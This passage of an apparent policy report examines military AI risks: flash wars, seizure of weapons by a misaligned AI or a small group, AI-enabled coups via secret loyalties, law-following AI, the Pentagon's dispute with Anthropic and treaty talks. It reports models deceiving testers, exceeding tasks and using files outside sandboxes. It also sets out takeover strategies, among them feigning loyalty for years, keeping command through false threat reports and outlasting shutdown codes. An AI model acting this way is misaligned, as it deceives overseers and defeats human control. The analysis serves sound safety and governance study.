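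The same governments have been unwilling to accept the principle from the United Nations. On December 1, 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the record of *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). A United Nations summary quotes the resolution's demand that "human control and oversight is maintained" over those systems. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained. The opponents in the committee vote a month earlier included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

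A government can favor human control and still not want the United Nations to supervise it. The United States said it opposed a broader resolution on military AI because the resolution could lead toward "a global governance regime," according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The disagreement continued into December 2026, when the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons used a UN conference to call on the nine nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control. All nine had boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

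The nuclear pledges, if kept, would largely close the first of the six routes for the seven countries that made them. The broader wording also offers some protection against bad information. But none of the pledges would prevent two conventional drone fleets from starting a flash war. A president might then have only minutes to make the nuclear decision that the pledge reserves for a human.

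## Seizure of the system by an AI or by a few people

Unlike a flash war, which requires no bad intentions on either side, a seizure is deliberate. An AI or a small group of people takes control of the weapons and uses them, or threatens to use them, against everyone else. An AI would do this only if its aims conflicted with those of its owners. A small group would need an AI that did whatever the group told it to.

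The argument that an AI might seize the system has four premises:

1. Governments will give an advanced AI wide authority over weapons.
2. The AI may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers or owners did not intend.
3. Authority over linked weapons makes misalignment deadlier.
4. People will not be able to take the authority back in time.

### Whether governments would hand over authority

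No government has announced a plan to put a general-purpose AI in command of its weapons, but competition pushes governments in that direction. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues, who cite the recommendation, expect that an AI race will speed up the automation of warfare. Turchin and Denkenberger expect armies to give AI one task after another, including logistics, targeting and strategic planning.

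Command could pass to an AI gradually, without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose an air force lets an AI redirect drones that have lost contact with their pilots. A year later the AI may choose targets inside zones that officers have drawn, and after a bad week at the front it may draw the zones too. Each step solves a real problem, so if the software works well, an AI seems likely to gain wide authority over drones, missile defenses and cyberweapons. Authority over nuclear weapons seems less likely because several nuclear powers have promised to let only humans decide whether to use them, though Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would do so.

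### The militarization drive

Misalignment comes in degrees. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless.

Developers can cause misalignment by rewarding the wrong thing. In one experiment, a program lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see, so it learned to put a bucket over its head. A program can also learn the wrong lesson from sensible rewards. One program learned to open chests with keys, but in a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

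Neither program sought power, but Turchin and Denkenberger argue that almost any AI with a far-reaching goal would. They call this tendency a militarization drive. Suppose an AI's only goal is to cure every disease on Earth. Its owners might switch it off before it finishes, governments might restrict it, and another company might build an AI with a different goal that competes for the same resources. The AI is more likely to succeed if it can defeat or deter all of them, so it has a reason to obtain weapons even though its goal is good. Turchin and Denkenberger count anything that can kill opponents, or change their will without negotiation, as a weapon, so hacking and manipulation count as well as missiles.

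They think an AI with many different goals would face the same pressure. If it refused to compete, a more aggressive AI might defeat it, so it would have to put its other goals aside until it had won. It might never return to them, because it could always imagine another enemy. The Soviet Union, for example, declared that it existed to improve workers' lives, but it spent a very large share of its resources on preparing for war.

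The reasoning is much weaker for limited goals. An AI that only had to schedule one airline's flights for a week would gain little from an army. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest building AI that does not develop new subgoals of this sort, but they warn that AIs without this restriction might gain an advantage.

### Why a misaligned AI might cooperate for years

Turchin and Denkenberger consider it a poor strategy for an AI to rebel soon after it is switched on, as Skynet does. The AI would have to escape and improve itself at the same time, and the two tasks conflict. Escaping is easier for a small program that pays close attention to its surroundings, while self-improvement requires a large program and a lot of attention to its own workings. The AI would also make enemies of its creators.

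An AI that cooperates with its owners gets chips, money and protection from them, and their engineers will repair it. Owners who want to dominate the world will also help it gain power outside the laboratory. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore expect military projects to get ahead of civilian ones, and think an AI might turn on its owners only after they have won together.

If they are right, years of good service would reveal little about an AI's real aims, because a loyal AI and a patient disloyal one would behave the same way. But waiting has a drawback that they do not discuss. Developers now replace their models every few months. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A model that waited for years would lose its position to a newer one, so waiting makes sense only if its successors are likely to share its aims.

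### Objections to power-seeking arguments

Thorstad's main objection to arguments of this kind is that they show power would be useful to an AI, but not that the AI would pursue it regardless of the harm. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Someone who predicts a catastrophe has to show that AIs would care so little about people that they would accept the permanent loss of human control to gain power.

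Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI will seek power. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues used a simplified model of an agent to argue that, in a certain sense, most possible goals favor keeping options open. A shut-down agent has no options, so most agents would have a reason to avoid shutdown. Thorstad denies that such theorems establish anything as extreme as a drive to disempower humanity. Developers also do not choose an AI's goals at random, so what holds for most possible goals may not hold for the goals of real systems.

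Thorstad adds that the well-known examples of misalignment often involve very simple programs. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and to say whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. The model said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

This shows that a language model can recognize a monstrous plan when someone describes it. It is weaker evidence of what a model will do during a long task with real tools, when nobody asks it for a moral judgment, because a model, like a person, may be able to explain why an act is wrong and still do it.

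The comparison with a bank robber also fits best when the AI starts without power. An AI that directs a targeting network is more like a guard whom the bank has already let into the vault. It could do harm by misusing the power it already had, without seeking more. Its developers also could not teach it never to hurt people, because hurting some people would be its job. They would have to teach it whom it may kill and under what circumstances, which is much easier to get wrong. Thorstad's objections make a sudden bid for world domination look less likely, but they are less reassuring about a misaligned AI that already commands an air force.

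### The alignment evidence of late 2026

Tests of current models provide more direct evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers during internal tests and to go beyond its assigned tasks. Observers had expected it to work much better than GPT-6 Astra without human help. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes a wider industry push to slow down increasingly autonomous systems until safety measures catch up.

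The decision is encouraging because the tests revealed the problem and OpenAI was willing to cancel a release over it. But one of the most experienced AI companies in the world had failed to train a model to behave as it wanted.

Anthropic reported better results in November, when it rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. When its testers deliberately weakened the barriers of a sandbox, a closed test environment, the model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 had. However, Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. In a British government evaluation, an early version almost always considered the possibility that it was being tested.

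Good behavior is weaker evidence when the model suspects that someone is watching, because it might behave well only when watched. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes behavior in real use harder to predict. The suspicion does not prove that the model is hiding anything, since many tests are obviously artificial. Researchers could compare how the model behaves when it does and does not suspect a test, but if it nearly always suspects one, they will have few cases to compare.

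OpenAI also tries to limit the damage that a misaligned model could do. In August 2026, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to better secure its research environments and to increase monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes sandboxing models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely when staff use them internally, and adding further protections after release.

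### What tests on assistants show about military use

These tests measure general tendencies, such as deceiving supervisors or exceeding permissions. They matter to armies because some military tools now run on commercial models. No army should let a model command anything if it deceives its developers during an office task.

A good result is less informative because the military version of a model may have had extra training, and training on a narrow task can change how a model behaves on other tasks. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without warning the user, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class. Training a model to plan lawful attacks might therefore do no wider harm, but someone would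 have to test the military version separately to find out.

The risk also grows with the number of decisions. Suppose a model exceeds its permissions in one of every 1,000 situations that could lead it to do so. An office assistant that meets one such situation a day will exceed its permissions about once in three years, while a targeting network that meets 5,000 a day will do so five times a day. In wartime, an enemy would also be trying to trick the model, and Rendall and colleagues point to extensive evidence that clever opponents can manipulate the most advanced models.

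The hardest thing to test is how a model would act if it had a real opportunity to seize power, because no laboratory can give it control of an army. A model that would turn on its owners only when it was sure of winning would therefore behave well in every sandboxed test.

### What linked weapons add to misalignment

If the AI in charge of a targeting network went beyond its task, it might attack a district that its commanders had never approved as a target, much as an AI assistant might open an app without permission.

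A misaligned AI doing office work would have to gain control of weapons by hacking, bribery or persuasion, and people could notice at any stage. One that already directed the targeting network could send orders through the usual channels, where they would look like any others. It still could not load a missile that soldiers had left unloaded, or use another bloc's weapons. A vastly superhuman AI might not need the network, but the premise that linked weapons make misalignment deadlier is well supported for an AI closer to human ability.

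Turchin and Denkenberger describe a danger specific to military AI. Its instructions divide people into enemies and everyone else, so an error in that division would turn the weapons on the wrong people. If two rival AIs each tried to destroy the other's side, between them they would be trying to kill everybody.

### Taking the authority back

Militaries have taken authority away from machines, as the US Air Force did after the Patriot shootings of 2003, but the Patriot's software could not resist. An AI that commanded a whole front would be much harder to remove. Switching it off in the middle of a campaign might lose the war, especially if the officers who used to do its work had retired. The commander would probably rely on the AI's own reports to learn of any misconduct. The AI might be able to keep its position without a fight by reporting that the enemy was about to attack.

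Engineers could design every weapon to stop working unless it receives a new code each day. Only people could issue the codes, using equipment the AI cannot reach. If they discovered a rogue AI, they could stop issuing codes, and it would lose the use of the weapons within a day. This would work fairly well for drones, which need fresh batteries and explosives anyway. But a day is long enough to launch every missile in the network. An enemy could also disarm the whole force by killing the people who issue the codes or jamming their signals, so generals would want codes that lasted longer.

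A seizure by an AI therefore depends mainly on whether the AI is seriously misaligned and whether people keep a way to stop it that does not rely on the AI itself. Developers in 2026 could sometimes catch dangerous behavior before release, but they could not rule it out. Militaries have more control over the means of stopping the AI, provided they build them before they come to depend on the system.

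### When the AI does what its owner wants

An AI that obeyed its owner perfectly would remove the danger of misalignment but could make a human tyrant more powerful. Turchin and Denkenberger expect an unusual person to be the first to use advanced AI to take over the world, probably someone ambitious and willing to take great risks, because cautious people would hold back. An AI aligned with that person would serve those ambitions.

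Until now, anyone trying to seize power has needed many helpers. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) explains that an elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs the army, the police and the bureaucracy, and the people in them may refuse.

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many of them moved slowly, and the special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. Within three hours of the declaration, 190 lawmakers had voted to end martial law. The deputy head of the intelligence agency said that the military's counterintelligence chief had asked him to help locate politicians on an arrest list, but that he thought the request was crazy and stopped writing down the names. A program that tracked phones could have located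 the people on that list in minutes, without judging whether the request was reasonable.

Soldiers do not always refuse orders to attack civilians, and one refusal may not prevent an attack. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and the army attacked without him. But a ruler who depends on people still has to worry about how many will disobey.

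Workers can resist as well. In March 1920, right-wing soldiers seized Berlin in the Kapp Putsch. A general strike and civil servants' refusal to cooperate brought down their government within days. O'Keefe and colleagues note that this protection, too, would weaken if AI replaced the workers.

### Killing or threatening chosen people

A dictator cannot kill everyone who might oppose him, because he needs people to run the country. But he may only have to silence the few hundred people who could organize the others, which is why the ability to select individuals matters so much for repression. If drones cost $500 each and a quarter of them reach their targets, killing 500 people would take 2,000 drones and cost $1 million. A government that already controls the roads and the airspace would need fewer drones, and it might have to kill only a handful of people before the rest fell silent.

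Governments have always been able to arrest or murder opponents, but each case requires police officers, guards or assassins who may refuse or talk. Surveillance has needed even more people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees in a country of 16 million. If AI reduced that staff a hundredfold, as Maven did with a targeting cell in US Army exercises, about 900 employees would be enough. This comparison is very rough, because the exercises measured targeting rather than surveillance, but a ruler can find 900 loyal people much more easily than 91,000.

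Software that searched a whole population for unknown opponents would mark many innocent people. That would be a serious fault for an army trying to obey the laws of war, but it might not bother a dictator, since arbitrary killings also frighten people.

### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

The most detailed study of the subject is *AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, also discusses it in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). The paper describes three routes:

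- *Open loyalty.* A head of state or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer to one person.
- *Secret loyalty.* Leaders of an AI project build a hidden loyalty into a model. It passes the army's security tests, and the army installs it in military robots, which later carry out a coup for the plotters.
- *Exclusive access.* A few people in a company or a government have sole use of an AI that is far better than any human at strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design. They use it to build up their power until they can stage a coup.

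The plotters would not have to automate the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces stayed out of the fight.

Open loyalty requires the least new technology, since a commander in chief already has the legal right to give most military orders. Secret loyalty is harder to assess. Nobody has publicly documented it in a deployed military system, but Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that they could train a model to misbehave only after a particular trigger, and that this behavior could persist through later safety training. Exclusive access matters most if one project gets far ahead of the others, which is the scenario considered in arguments about a decisive strategic advantage.

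Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies set and enforce rules against such misuse, check their models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several organizations. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading AI projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

### Divided agencies and rival suppliers

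Large democracies already divide armed power among many organizations. The United States has separate military services, National Guard units in every state, thousands of police forces and several intelligence agencies. A plotter who controlled one of them would have to defeat the others or persuade them to stay out. This division is a good reason to doubt that a few people could secretly take over the whole country. It offers less protection against a president, who commands all the military services and can often take command of the National Guard.

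Buying AI from rival suppliers would extend this division to software, but the value of doing so depends on how much force each supplier's AI controls. Suppose four suppliers each have an independent 10 percent chance of hiding a secret loyalty in their system. The chance that all four are disloyal is one in 10,000, but the chance that at least one is disloyal is about 34 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single supplier. Rival suppliers therefore protect a country only if no single supplier's AI controls enough force to win alone and the other forces would fight back instead of waiting to see who won.

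The suppliers would also have to be independent in practice, since two companies may sell different military programs that run on the same language model. The Pentagon, which already depends on Maven, would have to pay for alternatives that its officers have little immediate reason to want.

### AI that obeys the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose building a defense into the AI. They distinguish "AI henchmen," which break the law whenever that serves their owner and they can get away with it, from law-following AI, which is loyal only within the law. They compare law-following AI to soldiers, who have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the commander in chief.

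Fear of prison can deter a human official from breaking the law, but it does not deter an AI. Replacing an official with an AI can also leave the victim with nobody to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who stops a prisoner's medicine as a punishment, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. Under American law the prisoner could sue the warden. If an AI warden had deceived the medical staff into withholding the medicine, the prisoner might have no remedy, because the law does not treat the AI as a person and the state may be immune.

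In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that developers should design AI agents to obey the most important laws, particularly constitutional and criminal law. They stress that an agent should obey these laws even when its user instructs otherwise. Before a government used an agent for sensitive work, someone would have to demonstrate that it followed the law.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) questions whether developers can do this. Engineers can write a rule into ordinary software, but they train modern AI on examples, and its behavior does not reduce to fixed rules. If current methods cannot reliably stop a model from deceiving its testers, they cannot guarantee that it will obey a constitution either. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe the technology as "plausibly desirable."

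Laws written for people may also fit AI badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that an action that is harmless when a person does it can be harmful when AI does it at superhuman speed or scale. Police ordinarily watch a single suspect in a public square, but using AI to watch every citizen in every square could be the start of a dictatorship, even if no existing law forbids it. Many laws also depend on what a person intended, which is hard to establish for a machine.

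South Korea's martial law is a useful test case for an AI that follows the law. The constitution lets the president declare martial law in a national emergency but requires him to lift it if parliament votes for that. A law-following AI might have accepted the declaration but still refused to keep lawmakers out of the chamber. A clever plotter would prepare better, for example by changing the law first or telling the AI that terrorists had taken over the building. The AI would need information from outside the plotter's control, such as court rulings and public news.

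### Remedies that conflict

People who mainly fear a coup want an AI that will disobey a commander who gives unlawful orders. This makes the AI less obedient, which is a problem for people who mainly fear misalignment and want it to stop whenever its commander tells it to.

| Measure | Effect on seizure by an AI | Effect on seizure by people |
|---|---|---|
| The AI obeys every order from one commander | Less likely, if the obedience is reliable | More likely |
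| The AI may refuse to attack but always accepts shutdown | Little change | Less likely |
| The AI may use force to stop a coup | More likely | Less likely, if the AI judges correctly |
| Only a few people have access to the AI | Less likely, if secrecy prevents theft and they are careful | More likely |
| Several independent suppliers | Uncertain: more systems that could fail, but also more that could resist | Usually less likely |
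| People must load and release the weapons | Less likely | Less likely |

An AI can refuse to attack and still accept shutdown, which removes much of the conflict between guarding against a takeover by a few people and guarding against one by the AI. If the AI wrongly judged an order unlawful, its army would lose an attack it needed. That could be disastrous in a war, but it would not give the AI control of anything. An AI allowed to fight its own commander would be far more dangerous, because a misaligned one could claim to be defending the constitution. Plotters could still shut down an AI that only refuses and use other weapons. Shutdown should therefore disable the weapons too, and no one should be able to switch them back on alone.

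The two kinds of seizure could also happen together. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, an online post about Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's paper, argues that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI with the takeover and could not easily use other people to control it. If the coup succeeded and the AI handed over power, that would be some evidence that it was aligned with its owner, but the plotters would get this evidence only after the coup.

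Keeping people in charge of loading and releasing weapons protects against both dangers. But armies have stronger military reasons to abandon this measure than any other, because it requires more soldiers, puts them in danger and slows attacks.

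## Limits set by contracts, law and treaties

An army under pressure will drop a manual step that slows its attacks, unless a rule it cannot easily change requires the step. An AI company can write such a rule into a contract, a government into its own law, and a group of governments into a treaty. A rule's usefulness depends on which of the system's four properties it would block, who can enforce it, and whether anyone would notice a breach.

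### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-known attempt to limit military AI by contract led to a lawsuit. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

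In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law does not address some of what AI makes possible.

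The Pentagon held that the armed forces, not their suppliers, decide which lawful operations to carry out. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every AI contract. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the reasons given by Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei. Michael pointed out that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails and its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, which made Michael doubt that the software would keep working when the military needed it. Press reports connected the episode to the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei said the company had never objected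 to any particular operation.

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

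Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with it, even business unrelated to the military. In early March Hegseth made the label formal, and the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

### The court rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, which sent the dispute to two courts. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation made under the narrower law. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Lin also thought the Pentagon's continuing talks with Anthropic about work on its newer model,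 Mythos, were hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could simply choose another supplier.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

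The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reviewed the designation under a broader 2018 procurement law. In April it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to MeriTalk, the court reasoned that the company risked "relatively contained" financial harm, while a suspension would make judges manage how the military buys AI during a war. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the 2018 law covers any supplier able to manipulate a product so that it stops doing its job, whatever the supplier's motives. Anthropic said it had no "kill switch," but the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot use old versions forever.

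Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate," listed with words such as "sabotage," refers to deceptive acts, not to a restriction that a company openly puts in its contract. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings rest on different laws, so both can stand, but the courts also disagreed about the facts. Lin found that the government was retaliating against Anthropic's public criticism, while the appeals court found that it was reacting to a refused contract term. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is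 Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear this case too, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch.

The Pentagon has good reason to care who trains its models, since a supplier that can change a model's behavior could also secretly train it to be loyal to someone else. If the Pentagon had only ended its own contract with Anthropic, Claude would have remained in its contractors' products, and the majority accepted that removing Claude entirely was simpler than examining each use. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which a saboteur would not do. The majority's reasoning could also apply to a company that trained its model to refuse unlawful orders, which has been proposed as a defense against coups.

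### What other companies accepted, and what a contract can block

Elon Musk's xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" standard before the February deadline. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the deadline. The agreement allowed OpenAI's models to be used for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a term against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

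The wording on weapons in OpenAI's contract gives the military more freedom than Anthropic's did, because it prohibits only what other rules already prohibit. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules in force when it was signed, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit later by changing its policy. OpenAI also kept its models in the cloud, so they do not run on the drones themselves and its staff can see some of how the military uses them.

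According to Lin's order, Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. If a Pentagon office had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a journalist.

Anthropic's terms would have blocked only one of the system's four properties, decisions by machine, and only when those decisions were made with Claude. The surveillance term would have made it harder to select individuals, but only if they were Americans. The Pentagon could still have used another company's model, or a small vision program that no AI company controls once it is on a drone. A supplier's refusal can delay a project and draw public attention to it, but it cannot stop a government that has other suppliers.

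### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not ban them, though many people think it does. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires engineers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A person does not have to approve each attack. A commander may satisfy the requirement by deciding where and when to release an autonomous weapon, knowing what it is likely to hit.

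Most of the directive concerns procedure. The armed services must test autonomous weapons under realistic conditions, train the operators, and make the controls understandable. A group of senior officials must approve such a weapon before a service develops it and again before the service deploys it. If new software substantially changes what the weapon attacks or where it operates, the service must get approval again. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

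Several kinds of weapon do not need the senior review. One exemption covers supervised defenses of ships and bases, such as the Phalanx. Another covers "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. A drone that searches a city for a face on a human-approved list could fall under this exemption. The directive does not apply to cyberweapons at all.

The directive therefore blocks none of the four properties outright, though it slows the introduction of decisions by machine. The officials who enforce it work for the defense secretary, who can rewrite it. Congress passed a defense law in December 2023 that requires the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days, and another in December 2024 that requires yearly reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Legislators would have a fair chance of learning about a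 change to the policy, but neither law forbids one. The testing requirement also offers less protection now that Hegseth has cut the Pentagon's independent testing office by half.

### China and Russia

China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on their development. Its definition is very narrow, covering only weapons that cannot be stopped once started and that can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Such a ban would still allow a swarm of drones that hunted people but had an off switch.

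Russia argues that the existing laws of war are enough. It wrote in a 2024 paper, cited in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), that the UN talks should balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests. An American general who proposes to give up a capability will therefore be asked why Russia should be free to keep it.

### The existing laws of war

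The two rules in the laws of war that matter most here are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires attackers to aim at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

Neither distinction nor proportionality rules out any of the four properties. Distinction gives armies a reason to select individuals precisely, since they can comply more easily with a weapon that can tell a militant from his brother. Proportionality is harder to automate. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but someone has to judge how many civilian deaths killing a particular commander would justify. In Gaza, the Israeli army set those numbers by policy.

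Armies mostly enforce the laws of war on their own soldiers. International prosecutors can sometimes act, but the United States, Russia, China and Israel do not belong to the International Criminal Court. A prosecutor usually has to prove what the attacker knew and intended. If the attacker approved a list of 5,000 names drawn up by software, the evidence may show only that he trusted the software.

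### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed new rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries accepted a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as a first step toward treaty talks.

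The convention's review conference in November was supposed to take the next step. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

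Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. By Thursday evening, other delegations had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate," and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments." By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text no longer included a commitment to a treaty but still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly rejected those words too. An hour and a half later, they had been removed, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate."

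Under the final text, a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument by consensus, and governments will decide only afterward whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, also welcomed it but acknowledged that people might see the glass as half empty, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The experts now have a deadline and a definition to work from, but the countries that objected to the word "negotiate" in 2026 can still object to making the instrument binding in 2028.

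Support is much broader in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, though resolutions like the following are not binding. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. A similar resolution passed by 156 votes to 5 in committee in November 2025, with 8 abstentions, according to the coalition's *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

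One way around the blockage is for a treaty's supporters to request a negotiating conference. Stop Killer Robots (2026) cites a clause of the convention that lets a majority of its members, at least 65, have the UN secretary-general call one. The coalition counts 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one, so there may be enough votes. However, the conference would have to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the original treaty, which negotiators adopted by consensus in 1980, so Russia could claim a veto again.

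The other way is to negotiate outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They finished quickly because the countries least willing to give up the weapons stayed away. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty, and since 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main producers would influence their allies and suppliers, but it would not directly limit the three countries most able to build a global targeting system.

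### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) sets out the main proposal for what a treaty should contain. The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and those that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, but with limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situation and scale of their use. For example, a navy could keep its anti-missile guns, and an army could still use a Harpy to attack a radar.

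This proposal comes closer than any other to covering the features that define a global automated targeting system. Its ban on targeting people would forbid machines from deciding which individuals to attack. Its limits on area and duration would also restrict worldwide reach, because they would make it unlawful to leave an autonomous weapon searching for targets across a continent for years. Neither provision would prevent a country from linking many kinds of weapons in one network, and no major treaty proposal includes a ban on this.

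What a treaty covers would depend on how it defines an autonomous weapon. One reading of the UN experts' draft excludes drones that hunt people on a human-approved list. If negotiators kept that reading, a government could send drones after everyone on such a list without violating the treaty. A tool like Lavender would also remain legal as long as an officer approved each name, however brief the review, unless the treaty set a standard for meaningful human control.

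The convention applies to armed conflicts and excludes riots and similar disturbances, so a protocol to it would not cover a ruler who used such drones to kill opponents in peacetime. Human rights law forbids those killings, but the ruler may control the courts that would enforce it.

Apart from the claim that existing law is sufficient, the main argument against the proposal is that honest governments would comply while others cheated. The strength of this objection depends on how easy it is to cheat.

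### Checking a rule about software

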